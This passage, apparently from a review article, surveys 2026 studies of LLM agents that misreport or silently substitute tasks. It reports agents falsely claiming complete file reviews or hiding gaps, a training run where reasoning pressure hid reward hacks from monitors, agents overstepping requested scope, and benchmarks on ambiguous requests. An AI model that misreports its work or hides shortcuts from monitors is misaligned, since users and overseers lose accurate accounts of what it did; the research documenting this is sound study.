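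Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, ran a controlled test, which makes it easier to say what the agents should have told the user. They gave 12 models five jobs that required reading a set of files, such as auditing the security of a billing service or checking a collection of mathematical proofs. The files were small enough for every model to hold in its context, the text it can work with at once. They prompted the agents to report how they had scoped their review. Each model did each job 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three of the jobs, which left 1,140 runs.

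In 67.9% of the runs, the agent left at least one required file unread. A file counted as read if the agent saw even one line found only in that file. Another model compared the agent's final message and any saved report with the list of files the agent had seen. The researchers had also planted defects in the files so they could check what the incomplete reviews missed.

| What the agent did and reported | Share of runs | Planted defects missed |
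|---|---|---|
| Saw part of every file | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Left files unread and admitted a gap | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Left files unread and did not mention it | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Left files unread and claimed a complete review | 35.9% | 58.2% |

In 80.4% of the incomplete reviews, the agent misled the user by claiming that the review was complete or by not mentioning the gap. The rate ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. Agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects, but their users knew that the review was partial and could ask for the rest. When an agent falsely claimed that its review was complete, it had missed more than half of the defects, and the user had no warning.

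Smyth and colleagues ran 1,200 further trials in which they either required or prohibited subagents, additional agents that take on part of a job. More reviews were complete when subagents were required, but the remaining incomplete ones were no more honest. For the Claude models, the share of incomplete reviews that misled the user went up.

The rates may not apply to ordinary work. The researchers used only five jobs and made them demanding because simpler sets of files did not reliably produce the behaviour. They developed the jobs mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models. Still, the jobs were feasible, and the prompts did not encourage the agents to hide a gap.

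### Training that can teach silence

A grader who judges an agent's work by its report may teach the agent to leave things out of the report. Smyth and colleagues suggest that such a grader could prefer a report that claims a complete review to one that admits a gap, so training would penalise admitting the gap.

The researchers also offer an explanation that does not require a mistaken grader. If the training tasks are easy enough that a model always does the work it reports, training cannot distinguish doing the work from saying it is done. A model could learn either habit, and the difference would appear only later, on a long or tedious job. The researchers did not test these explanations. They note that OpenAI blamed false claims by its o3 model partly on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful, and responded by rewarding honest admissions of failure on impossible tasks.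 The three GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, still misled the user in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews.

Google has published more direct evidence that training can suppress disclosure. It concerns reward hacking, in which a model takes a shortcut that earns a good score in training without doing the task as its developers intended. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), analyses a small training run, separate from any production model, that put pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning.

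During the run, words related to hacking became 61% less common, while features of the model's solutions that are associated with hacking became 26% more common. Anyone who monitored only the reasoning might therefore have wrongly concluded that the model was taking fewer shortcuts. The share of hacks that the model did not mention also rose, from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks grew by 26% as well, unmentioned hacks became about four times as common (1.26 × 36.4/11.2 ≈ 4.1).

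In a comparable run after Google had hidden the model's thoughts, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This makes it more likely that pressure on the reasoning caused the decline, rather than some other effect of continued training.

The 36.4% is a share of the model's shortcuts, not of all its answers, and it describes private reasoning rather than messages to users. One small run cannot show how large the effect would be elsewhere, but it shows that a penalty aimed at bad behaviour can remove mention of the behaviour without stopping it. A developer who penalised every admission of a changed task could get the same result.

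### When the summary is all the user reads

Someone watching an agent work may catch a substitution when they see the agent open the wrong file or wonder why it is editing the settings page. Developers seem to be watching less. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite a small study of four software engineers whose attention declined as a task went on, and interviews with 17 developers who relied on spot checks and rules of thumb instead of a full review.

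A simple calculation shows why this makes disclosure more valuable. Let w be the chance that a user would notice a substitution by watching or inspecting the work, and d the chance that the report discloses it. If the two are independent, the chance that the substitution stays hidden is:

(1 − w)(1 − d)

The following values are only illustrative:

| Chance of noticing without the report (w) | Hidden if d = 0.2 | Hidden if d = 0.8 | Reduction |
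|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 16% | 4% | 12 percentage points |
| 0.1 | 72% | 18% | 54 percentage points |

The same improvement in reporting prevents more than four times as many hidden substitutions when the user has almost stopped checking. The chance that the model reports a substitution and the chance that the user checks for one may not be independent, since a confident report can lead a user not to check. A misleading report would then be worse than one that just doesn't mention the substitution.

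Problems discovered late also take time to resolve. In the cases that Yang and colleagues traced, all of which the user had noticed, dealing with a challenged claim took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent activity (median 5.6 minutes).

The next reader of a report may be another agent, which has even less chance to remember what happened. In one session, an agent created four task files and reported that pending tasks had risen from 6 to 14, when the correct total was 10. The agent had also put the wrong total in the project's status file, where any agent resuming the work could have relied on it. It corrected the file only after the user asked how the number had risen so much.

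## Measuring substitution when the intended task is known

To count substitutions, researchers need to know both what an agent did and what the user wanted, but the agent's log records only what it did. Several groups have therefore started with tasks that have an agreed answer, removed part of the request, and graded the result against the complete request.

### The paired design

Each task has a complete version and an incomplete one, and the same evaluator scores both. In the manager's case, the complete version could ask what share of the departed customers had complained. The incomplete version could ask only for the overlap between leaving and complaining, as a percentage. The evaluator would expect 40% either way. If S is a model's average score, the effect of the missing information is:

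Δ = S(incomplete versions) − S(complete versions)

A model that fails both the complete and incomplete versions of a task may be unable to do it. If it does well on the complete versions and badly on the incomplete ones, the missing information is the likely cause, because the model, its tools and the marking are the same for both. This holds only if the edit removed nothing else that matters, and if there are enough tasks to rule out luck.

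A lower score is not yet evidence of silent task substitution. Researchers also need to know:

- the share of runs in which the model did an unintended task
- the share of those runs in which it disclosed this
- the quality of the work, judged as an attempt at the task the model actually did

Suppose a model does an unintended task in 50 of 100 runs and discloses this in 10 of them. In the other 40, it does the unintended task competently in 30 and badly in 10. Only the 30 competent, undisclosed runs count as silent task substitution, so the rate is 30%. This rate cannot be calculated from the average score.

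### Two columns and one target

*Ambig-DS*, the data science benchmark by Stoisser and colleagues, comes closest to measuring all three. In its notation, an agent starts with an observation o, which consists of a prompt and a package of data. Before it can build anything, it has to settle on a framing:

θ = (T, M)

T is the target, the quantity to predict. M is the objective, which covers both the measure used to evaluate the predictions and the form they must take. C(o) is the set of framings that the prompt and data reasonably allow. A complete task allows only the intended framing, θ*, and an ambiguous one allows at least two. An unflagged misframing occurs when the model submits work under any framing other than θ* without asking. The model should ask whenever C(o) contains more than one framing, and otherwise proceed with the task.

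The benchmark has 51 pairs of tasks with an ambiguous target and 61 with an ambiguous objective. The researchers adapted them from the benchmarks DSBench and MLE-bench and kept the original evaluators. A language model and human reviewers checked that each edited task still allowed at least two plausible framings, and that the choice between them mattered. This check eliminated 37 of the 149 tasks screened.

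Each task with an ambiguous target needed a decoy column as believable as the real one. In the bike-sharing task, for example, val_1 was the real target and val_2 was the decoy. To make a decoy, the researchers scored each row using features that had little to do with the real target. They then assigned the real target's values to rows in the order of those scores, so the decoy contained the same numbers in different rows. Finally, they added noise until a standard prediction method did about equally well on both columns. Six ways of guessing the real target, some of which used frontier models, were right between 49% and 63% of the time, and none was clearly better than chance.

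The researchers also replaced informative column names, such as those for the season and the temperature, with codes. Losing this information, which is unrelated to the choice of target, could lower the scores by itself. It seems to have had little effect, because agents that asked a question and then predicted the right column scored about as well as agents did on the complete versions.

The edits to the objective were simpler. One task is to detect cacti in aerial photographs. The original prompt states that submissions will be evaluated on how well the predicted probabilities rank photographs with a cactus above those without. The ambiguous prompt mentions only "a standard evaluation procedure for this task", which leaves unclear whether the agent should submit probabilities or yes-or-no answers.

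### What the five agents did

The researchers tested five models in the same agent software. Each model did the complete tasks, the ambiguous tasks, and the ambiguous tasks with a chance to ask one question. These are the results for ambiguous targets, with scores from 0 to 1:

| Model | Score, complete | Score, ambiguous | Score with a question | Unintended target, ambiguous | Unintended target with a question |
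|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 43% | 2% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 47% | 18% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 59% | 4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 39% | 4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 63% | 24% |

Without asking a question, the agents submitted valid work on an unintended target in 39% to 63% of runs. Stoisser and colleagues count all of these as unflagged misframings. The rates show how often an agent went ahead when it could only guess. They aren't evidence of poor judgement about which column to use, because an agent that picked one of the two columns at random would be wrong half the time.

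An agent can also invent a target. In the original bike-sharing data, total rentals are the sum of two columns, one for casual riders and one for registered riders, both of which the researchers had removed. Gemini 3 Flash took val_1 and val_2 to be those columns and predicted their sum. The guess was sensible for anyone who knew the original data, but one column was the real total and the other was a decoy. The score fell from 0.937 on the complete task to 0.692, and returned to 0.937 when the agent could ask which target was right.

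The average scores also break down by what the agent worked on. GPT-5.4 predicted the intended target in 27% of ambiguous runs, with an average score of 0.85, and an unintended one in 63%, with an average of 0.14. The remaining runs produced no valid result and scored 0:

0.27 × 0.85 + 0.63 × 0.14 ≈ 0.32

Most of the loss therefore came from work on the wrong target. The evaluator compared every prediction with the intended target, so even a nearly perfect model of the decoy would have scored poorly. The 0.14 therefore does not show that the work was bad. *Ambig-DS* confirms that these submissions were valid, but it does not show how good they were for the task the agent had chosen.

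### Wrong objectives and token baselines

When the objective was missing, agents failed in two ways. Some built a real model for a different objective. In a task to predict which requests for free pizza succeed, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted zeros and ones where the evaluator needed probabilities, and its score fell from 0.589 to 0.340. Other agents submitted a trivial baseline, such as a copied sample file or the same prediction for every row.

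| Model | Wrong objective | Wrong objective with a question | Token baseline | Token baseline with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5% | 0% | 11% | 11% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 13% | 0% | 49% | 46% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% | 0% | 21% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13% | 3% | 33% | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11% | 0% | 8% | 11% |

Stoisser and colleagues combine wrong objectives and token baselines, and report silent failure in 16% to 62% of runs. Only the wrong objectives fit the definition of silent task substitution. The token baselines may also have little to do with ambiguity. Letting agents ask a question nearly eliminated wrong objectives but substantially reduced token baselines only for Claude Haiku 4.5. If the other agents had given up because they didn't know the objective, learning it should have helped them too.

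### How silent the misframings were

The agents almost never flagged their choice of target as an assumption that the user could overrule. Many final answers named the chosen target without mentioning that there had been a choice, which falls between flagging the assumption and hiding it. This happened in 75% of answers from Gemini 3 Flash and 12% of those from Claude Haiku 4.5.

Whether that counts as disclosure is debatable. A user who wanted val_2 and reads that the agent predicted val_1 has what they need to spot the problem. A user who doesn't know that there are two columns will probably read past it. The stricter standard gives the 39% to 63% that the researchers report. A rough estimate under the looser standard multiplies each model's share of unintended targets by its share of answers that acknowledged no choice at all:

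| Model | Unintended target | No choice acknowledged | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43% | 25% | 11% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 47% | 50% | 24% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 59% | 88% | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39% | 44% | 17% |
| GPT-5.4 | 63% | 30% | 19% |

The estimate assumes that agents disclosed their choice of target as often when it was wrong as when it was right. GPT-5.4 worked on an unintended target more often than any other model, but it usually said which target it had used, so Claude Haiku 4.5 has the highest estimated rate of silent substitution by a wide margin.

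The agents' written reasoning suggests that substitution has different causes in the two halves of the benchmark. When there were two candidate columns, Gemini 3 Flash explicitly noted the ambiguity in 64% of runs, so its choice of column was often deliberate. When the objective was missing, no model explicitly noted this in any run, and four of the five did not even hint at a problem. A missing objective is harder to notice than two similar columns side by side, because the agent has to think of it unprompted.

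### What one question recovered

In the runs with a question, the agent could look through the data and then ask one question of up to 50 words before building anything. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.6, answered from a file that contained the truth, and named the target only if the agent asked about it.

This recovered between 60% and 89% of the score that the agents had lost to ambiguous targets. GPT-5.4 lost 0.29 and recovered 0.20. The agents could therefore use the information once they had it. The client in this test was always available and always right. Real clients are less reliable, but they also allow more than one question.

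The researchers then varied the instructions about asking. A permissive prompt allowed agents to ask one question or write "NONE". A cautious prompt added that they should ask only if they could not determine the task from the prompt and data, and that unnecessary questions carried a penalty. Each cell below shows how often the agent asked on ambiguous tasks, then on complete ones. An ideal agent would score 100% and 0%.

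| Model | Target, permissive | Target, cautious | Objective, permissive | Objective, cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98%, 88% | 96%, 2% | 95%, 95% | 16%, 5% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 100%, 98% | 51%, 8% | 79%, 87% | 0%, 5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100%, 100% | 67%, 2% | 100%, 100% | 5%, 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98%, 51% | 94%, 0% | 100%, 33% | 70%, 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94%, 65% | 33%, 4% | 100%, 87% | 0%, 0% |

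Under the permissive prompt, most agents asked questions on nearly every task. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked a question on every complete task, usually about style. Under the cautious prompt, four of the five agents asked a question on at most 16% of the tasks with a missing objective, and two of those four never asked. The prompt's wording changed how often the agents asked much more than it improved their ability to tell when a question was necessary.

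Stoisser and colleagues conclude that no combination of model and prompt was well calibrated in both halves of the benchmark. The other models' results support this, but it is slightly too strong for Gemini 3.1 Pro. With the cautious prompt, that model never asked an unnecessary question, and it asked a question on 94% of tasks with an ambiguous target and 70% of those with a missing objective. All five models tested now have successors.

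### Good work on a different question

Tests of deep research agents, which search the web over many steps and write a cited report, provide some evidence about how well agents do a task the user didn't intend. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, took questions from three benchmarks and removed technical terms, preferences about the answer, and details such as the period or population. They based these edits on 176 cases in which three junior researchers had rephrased a question to an agent and added something they had left out.

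The researchers scored each report on coverage, which measures how well it meets the criteria for the complete question, and citation precision, which is the share of cited documents that support the claims they accompany. Removing all three kinds of detail from questions in the ResearchQA benchmark reduced coverage by 60% to 65%. On the other two benchmarks, coverage fell by 26% to 53%. For the two agents whose citations the researchers could check, citation precision changed by about 2 percentage points or less, which was not statistically significant.

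One question was about the benefits and risks of inhaled tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, after a tonsillectomy. When the question didn't mention tonsillectomy, the agent wrote mostly about patients who cough up blood. Its coverage score fell from 0.83 to 0.42, although the report still discussed the same drug, bleeding and safety.

Someone who wanted advice about tonsillectomies would have received a well-supported answer to a different question. But the shortened question makes sense on its own, and nobody could have guessed from it that the user meant tonsillectomies. The fall in coverage shows what users lose by leaving something out, but it is weaker evidence of whether agents overlook gaps they could have noticed.

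The same problem affects the paper's figures on disclosure. In 47% to 97% of runs, depending on the agent, the benchmark and the missing detail, the agent showed no sign of recognising that anything was missing, but these include some runs in which there was nothing to recognise. The classification also covered the agents' reasoning, not just their final reports, so an assumption could count as stated even if the user would never have seen it.

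In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) separated finished work from acceptable work more sharply. They wrote seven versions of each of 48 tasks, one complete and six with ambiguous or missing information. They tested five models on these in four harnesses (the software that manages a model's context and tools). One score recorded whether the agent completed the task, and another recorded whether it obeyed all the restrictions in the complete version. The table shows results for the complete version and the three with missing information.

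| Version | Completed the task | Obeyed the restrictions | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Background information missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Restrictions missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

An agent with no clear goal usually fails to complete the task, and the user is likely to notice. An agent that doesn't know the restrictions finishes as often as before, and the result looks normal. The 0% is partly due to the design, because the researchers provided tools that broke the restrictions and then deleted the warnings against using them. Breaking a restriction also doesn't always mean doing a different task. Still, the table shows why checking that the work is finished can miss a gap in the request.

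### When the user doesn't know either

In *Ambig-DS*, only the client can supply the missing information. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark, TiGanEval, in which the user doesn't know everything the task requires, but the agent can work out the rest from the project's files, records and test runs.

Their main example is an online shop where payments keep timing out. The owner asks the agent to "Add a retry module to pay again". The logs show that a payment that timed out has usually gone through, and that only the confirmation was lost. A module that simply pays again will charge many customers twice. The paper distinguishes three sets of requirements:

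- True requirements are the conditions that the finished work must meet, including that each order is charged exactly once.
- Stated requirements are the ones the user puts in the instruction, based on a partial and possibly mistaken understanding.
- Inferred requirements are the agent's own working estimate of the true ones.

Each true requirement r is a test that equals 1 if the delivered work x passes and 0 if it does not. The outcome is their product:

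U(x) = r₁(x) × r₂(x) × … × rₙ(x)

U(x) is a product, so one failed requirement makes it 0. Liu and colleagues call an agent's outcome aligned if it reaches U(x) = 1 while the stated requirements are still incomplete. An agent that follows the instruction literally infers no requirements beyond the stated ones.

TiGanEval has 40 software tasks and 24 research tasks, each with five true requirements. AI agents drafted the tasks from fully specified ones, and human experts reviewed and repaired them. The user's first message covers none of the requirements in 39% of tasks, one in 50%, and two in 11%. GPT-5.6-Terra plays the user. If a submission fails, the simulated user learns of one visible consequence, such as a customer who paid twice, and writes a new message. The agent can submit up to four times.

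The researchers compared three conditions:

- In the literal condition, the agent gets the incomplete instruction and must treat it as the whole specification.
- In the partial condition, it gets the same instruction, with a warning that the owner's messages are evidence and may be incomplete or wrong about causes.
- In the full condition, it gets the same warning, but the instruction states all five requirements. It can submit only once.

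Comparing the literal and partial conditions shows the effect of telling an agent to look beyond the instruction, and comparing partial with full shows the effect of giving it the missing requirements. The table gives the share of tasks in which each of the eight frontier models met all five requirements.

| Model | Literal, first submission | Partial, first submission | Partial, by the fourth | Full |
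|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 3.1% | 10.9% | 29.7% | 64.1% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 1.6% | 4.7% | 28.1% | 68.8% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 0.0% | 3.1% | 23.4% | 60.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | 3.1% | 21.9% | 59.4% | 75.0% |
| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 10.9% | 28.1% | 62.5% | 81.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 18.8% | 25.0% | 60.9% | 81.3% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 9.4% | 10.9% | 31.3% | 78.1% |
| MiMo-v2.6-Flash | 6.3% | 18.8% | 45.3% | 82.8% |

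The models' success rates on the first submission were 53 to 67 percentage points lower when the instruction was incomplete, even with the warning. Few real users would think to give such a warning.

All-or-nothing marking makes the loss look larger than counting individual requirements does. Kimi-K3 met 92.2% of individual requirements in the full condition and 68.8% in the partial one, a drop of 23 points, but its success rate fell by 53 points. If a task's five requirements passed or failed independently, a pass rate of 0.92 would give a success rate of about 0.92⁵ = 66%, and a pass rate of 0.69 would give only 16%. The eight models lost between 23 and 43 points on individual requirements. Which measure is better depends on the job. All-or-nothing marking suits a payment module, for example, because one that meets four of five requirements but charges customers twice is less than 80% as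 useful as a correct one.

Feedback helped mainly with the problem the user had just reported. After the first submission, the frontier models fixed 37% to 59% of reported requirements by the next submission, but they met at most 18% of the remaining requirements before anyone mentioned them. They had more trouble with research tasks than with software tasks. An agent can often discover a broken software requirement by running the program, but a research requirement, such as which controls a study needs, may appear only in records that the agent has to read.

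### A compliance figure with the wrong total

One of the software tasks resembles the manager's question about departed customers. The owner of a group of online services wanted a nightly check for unexpected changes in their settings, with one compliance figure per environment for a Monday review. The instruction did not specify which services to count in the total, but the project's documentation defined the total as all services in the approved baseline.

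GPT-5.6-Luna met all five requirements on its first attempt when given the complete instruction, but only one when given the incomplete instruction. After its second submission, the user reported that the number of services in a nightly summary didn't match the baseline. The model then corrected the total, and it met the last requirement on its fourth attempt. Kimi-K3 met three of the five requirements before receiving any feedback.

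GPT-5.6-Sol met two and never improved. It fixed the first symptom the user reported, then ran into a second symptom of the same problem. After checking its work against its own understanding of the rules, it twice resubmitted the project unchanged.

### Rules that the agents made up

Liu and colleagues examined 100 failed attempts from the partial condition and gave each one a main cause:

| Main cause | Attempts |
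|---|---|
| Used its own rule in place of one that the project documents | 25 |
| Ran a test that showed the violation, but never fixed it | 21 |
| Fixed the reported case, but not the rule behind it | 11 |
| Followed the owner's mistaken belief despite contrary records | 10 |
| Never ran the test that would have settled the matter | 5 |
| Broke a requirement that it had already met | 4 |
| Got stuck in a loop, ran out of budget or otherwise broke down | 24 |

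The first row is closest to silent task substitution. The agent implements a definite rule and defends it across submissions, but it is not the project's rule. The ten attempts that followed the owner's mistaken belief are closer to a Type III error in Kimball's sense, because the agent solved the problem the owner described, which was not the owner's actual problem.

Neither row gives a rate of silent substitution. TiGanEval scores only the delivered project, not what the agent says about it. An agent that warned the shop owner about possible double charges would get the same score as one that said nothing. The 100 attempts also include some by four small models, which mostly broke down before reaching a point where they could misunderstand the task.

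### Planning first did not help

Liu and colleagues tested with three models whether a developer can catch a misreading by making the agent plan before it acts. The agent first investigated the project, without being able to edit it, and wrote a plan. It then carried out the plan and submitted once.

| Model | Requirements met, without and with a plan | Success, without and with a plan |
|---|---|---|
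| GPT-5.6-Luna | 41.6%, 45.9% | 3.1%, 3.1% |
| Kimi-K3 | 68.8%, 55.3% | 21.9%, 17.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 66.3%, 55.0% | 25.0%, 21.9% |

Success did not rise for any of them, and where it fell, the difference was only two or three of the 64 tasks, which could be chance. The falls of 11 to 14 points in requirements met are less likely to be chance, because repeated runs of the partial condition with two of the models varied by only about 1 to 3 points. The researchers found that agents often stopped exploring too early and then faithfully followed a plan that covered only part of the task. The two phases also shared one budget of actions, so planning may have left fewer actions for the work. This was one simple form of planning, and no user saw the plan before the agent carried it out.

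### Asking or working it out

In *Ambig-DS*, the agent should ask for the intended target because it cannot be determined from the prompt and data. Gemini 3 Flash went wrong on the bike-sharing task because it tried to work out the target from what it knew. In TiGanEval, by contrast, the agent should work out the answer itself. Asking often won't help, because the simulated user is instructed to say when a question goes beyond what it knows and send the agent back to the project.

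Good performance on one benchmark therefore doesn't guarantee good performance on the other. An agent that asks about everything would do well on the ambiguous half of *Ambig-DS* and gain little in TiGanEval. To do well on both, an agent must judge accurately whether the available evidence settles the matter, and this is relevant to the rule for when to ask.

Stoisser and colleagues take the intended task from the original benchmark and use it only for scoring, while Liu and colleagues take it from the project. The shop owner never thought about double charges but would certainly not have wanted them, so it is reasonable to treat charging once as part of the intended task. Other cases are less clear, because a convention in a project's records may be out of date, or the owner may want to abandon it.

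An agent that looks beyond its instructions can also do more than the user wanted. In one real session that Tang and colleagues studied, a developer wanted a minimal change to allow empty values in one database column, and the agent turned it into a full migration workflow. In about 10% of the episodes in that study, an agent acted beyond the stated scope. TiGanEval checks only its five requirements, so it does not penalize unwanted additions unless they break one of them.

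Real programming sessions suggest that agents need to be able both to infer unstated requirements and to get them from the user. Liu and colleagues studied 100 sessions from the SWE-chat collection, with an average of 17 user messages each. In 56% of the sessions, the first instruction left out an important requirement that emerged later. Annotators judged that the agent could have inferred 52% of the useful later requirements before the user stated them, but would have had to rely on the user for the other 48%.

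The annotators counted a missing requirement as inferable if anything earlier in the session pointed to it, including errors and results that appeared only after work began. Some of the 52% became apparent only because the agent had already tried something, so the share that an agent could have inferred at the start is lower.

### From test tasks to ordinary requests

None of these results measures how often silent task substitution happens in everyday use. The incomplete first instructions in *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) do not show this rate, because users often supply the rest as they go. *SWE-chat* reports that agents rarely stopped to ask for clarification, while users corrected, rejected or interrupted them in about half of all turns. A language model that rated the success of each session still gave 87.5% of sessions at least 50 out of 100.

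Tang and colleagues traced 44% of the misread intentions in their sessions to a gap in the developer's instruction. This supports the idea that incomplete requests cause misreadings in practice, at least among the misreadings developers objected to.

For requests that are ambiguous, a rough formula shows what is missing:

silent rate = a × m × (1 − d)

The silent rate, meaning the share of all requests on which ambiguity leads to an undisclosed substitution, is a × m × (1 − d). Here a is the share of all requests that are ambiguous in a way that matters, m is the share of those on which the model does an unintended task, and d is the share of unintended tasks that it discloses. *Ambig-DS* estimates m and d for one kind of work, but it can't estimate a because it made every test request ambiguous on purpose. If m is 50% and d is 0, the silent rate is 1% when a is 2% and 20% when a is 40%.

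The values of m and d may not carry over to ordinary requests either. A data scientist who receives two unlabelled columns can often check last month's report or remember what the client cares about, but *Ambig-DS* deliberately removes such clues. The tests may be too easy in other respects, because the columns sit next to each other in a small table, whereas a real ambiguity may lie in a single word of a long conversation.

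Simulated users add another uncertainty because real clients report problems less reliably. Liu and colleagues regenerated 30 of their simulated user's messages five times each, and 96% of the new versions reported exactly what the user had observed and nothing more. That makes the test consistent, but real clients may mention only part of what they noticed, blame the wrong cause, or accept the work without trying it.

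On more than one benchmark, agents go ahead when they should check. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested this with 69 tasks in running and maintaining software systems. When it was unclear which system an instruction referred to, agents tended to guess instead of confirming, and they were hardly more careful when a mistake could do more damage.

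## Detecting substitution when the intended task is not known

The benchmarks described so far could count substitutions because their designers kept the complete request and checked the work against it. In ordinary use, nobody has a complete statement of the task to check against. Anyone looking for a substitution has only the request, the answer and perhaps a log of the work, and must search these for signs that the model did a different task.

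### Polling several readers

If people read a request differently, at least some of them would carry out the wrong task. Don Gause and Jerry Weinberg based an ambiguity poll on this idea, which *Measuring Requirements Ambiguity* (2014) describes. Several people independently imagine a solution to the same requirement and estimate a number for it, such as its cost. The ratio of the highest estimate to the lowest measures the ambiguity.

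About a thousand people had one minute each to think of a response to "Design a transportation device". Their estimates of the manufacturing cost ranged from $10 to $1.5 billion. In a more practical case, 14 qualified people estimated the cost of a system to handle a manufacturer's catalogue requests. Their estimates ranged from $15,000 to $3 million, and the company's president halted the feasibility study until someone wrote a clearer requirement.

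Cost estimates only roughly indicate what system each person has in mind. Two people may picture the same system and disagree about what programmers charge, or picture different systems that cost the same. The ratio also depends only on the highest and lowest estimates, so it tends to grow as more people take part. If all 14 people had made the same wrong assumption, their estimates might have been close together and the president would have gone ahead.

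Later researchers compared readers' interpretations directly. Chantree, Nuseibeh and colleagues (2006), in *Identifying Nocuous Ambiguities in Natural Language Requirements*, treated ambiguity as depending on both the text and the particular group reading it. Chantree (2007), in *Identifying nocuous ambiguity in natural language requirements*, surveyed people about sentences in which it was unclear which words "and" or "or" joined. An ambiguity is nocuous if readers disagree too much about its meaning, and innocuous otherwise. The threshold is adjustable. If eight of ten readers agree, a team writing a newsletter tool might accept the sentence, while a team writing reactor software might rewrite it.

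A survey like this can detect ambiguities that no single reader has noticed, because it compares readers' interpretations instead of asking them whether the sentence is ambiguous. Surveys are slow, so Chantree also built rules that predict readers' judgments from language statistics. With suitable thresholds, these rules improved on simple baselines by 28%. But both methods detect only disagreement between readers, so neither flags a sentence that all readers misunderstand in the same way.

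### Sampling several answers from one model

With a language model, a poll is cheap, because a developer can send the same request many times and compare the results. Mu, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *ClarifyGPT*, did this for programming problems, in four steps:

1. A model writes some test inputs, and a program makes many more by altering them slightly.
2. The model writes several solutions to the same problem.
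3. The system runs every solution on the same inputs and groups together those that give the same outputs.
4. If there is more than one group, the system treats the request as ambiguous and shows the model one solution from each group, so that it can write a question about the difference.

If a model writes several programs for a request to sort a list, some might sort upwards and others downwards. One method flags problems whose solutions disagree in this way. In one set of 427 problems, it flagged 140. Ten people then answered clarifying questions about those problems, and GPT-4's success rate on the whole set rose from 71% to 81%. However, the participants could see test cases with the expected outputs, so they knew the intended behaviour better than many real users would. Solutions to a clear problem can also disagree if some of them contain bugs, so a flag does not prove that the request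 was ambiguous.

Researchers often summarise the disagreement with a measure called entropy. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of samples in each group, the entropy in bits is:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Suppose a model writes ten programs to answer the manager's question about departed customers. Six divide by the customers who left and return 40%, and four divide by those who complained and return 20%. Then:

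H = −0.6 log₂ 0.6 − 0.4 log₂ 0.4 ≈ 0.44 + 0.53 = 0.97 bits

| How ten samples divide into groups | Entropy |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0 |
| 9 and 1 | 0.47 bits |
| 6 and 4 | 0.97 bits |
| 5 and 5 | 1 bit |
| 4, 3 and 3 | 1.57 bits |

When the entropy is 0.97 bits, the manager should get a question or at least a warning. But if all ten programs return 20%, the entropy is 0, just as it would be if they all returned 40%.

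The grouping also depends on the inputs. If the developer ran the ten programs on a file in which the number of customers who had complained equaled the number who had left, both calculations would give the same percentage, and all ten programs would fall into one group.

Entropy depends only on the sizes of the groups, so it treats two programs that differ on one rare input the same as two that differ on every input. *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) adds a measure of how much the groups differ. *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (2026) avoids sampling when the system is in use. It trains a small classifier to predict from the model's internal state whether entropy will be high or low, in one version before the model has written anything. If all the samples misread a training request in the same way, entropy would be low, and the classifier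 would learn to treat such requests as safe.

*Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) applies the grouping to programs from several models, which can help when one model has a fixed habit that others don't share. In Wunderlich's first round of car-wash answers, 42 of 53 models answered "walk" and 11 answered "drive", an entropy of 0.74 bits. Comparing the models would have flagged the disagreement, but a majority vote would have chosen the wrong answer.

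### When every sample shares the same wrong reading

*Clarity Is Not Assumed* (2026) rewrote 1,304 programming tasks in four ambiguous ways each and found that the ambiguity led models to write programs that behave differently from one another. But a method that looks for disagreement also needs agreement between programs to be a reliable sign that the request is clear.

*Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (Richter and Papadakis, 2026) tested this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B. One task asked for a function that returns the maximum value in a list containing whole numbers, decimals and text. Every time, Claude wrote a function that returns the largest number, whole or decimal, but the task's tests required the largest whole number. Anyone who looked only for disagreement among Claude's answers would have concluded that the request was clear.

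They call this "detrimental semantic collapse", meaning that all the samples behave alike and all are wrong. With ten samples per task, it affected at least 10% of the tasks in MBPP, a set of simple Python problems, in their original wording. When the wording was ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory, it affected between 23% and 55%, depending on the model and the kind of flaw. Disagreement between samples did rise on average, so it is still informative when it appears, but on many tasks the samples were wrong and still agreed.

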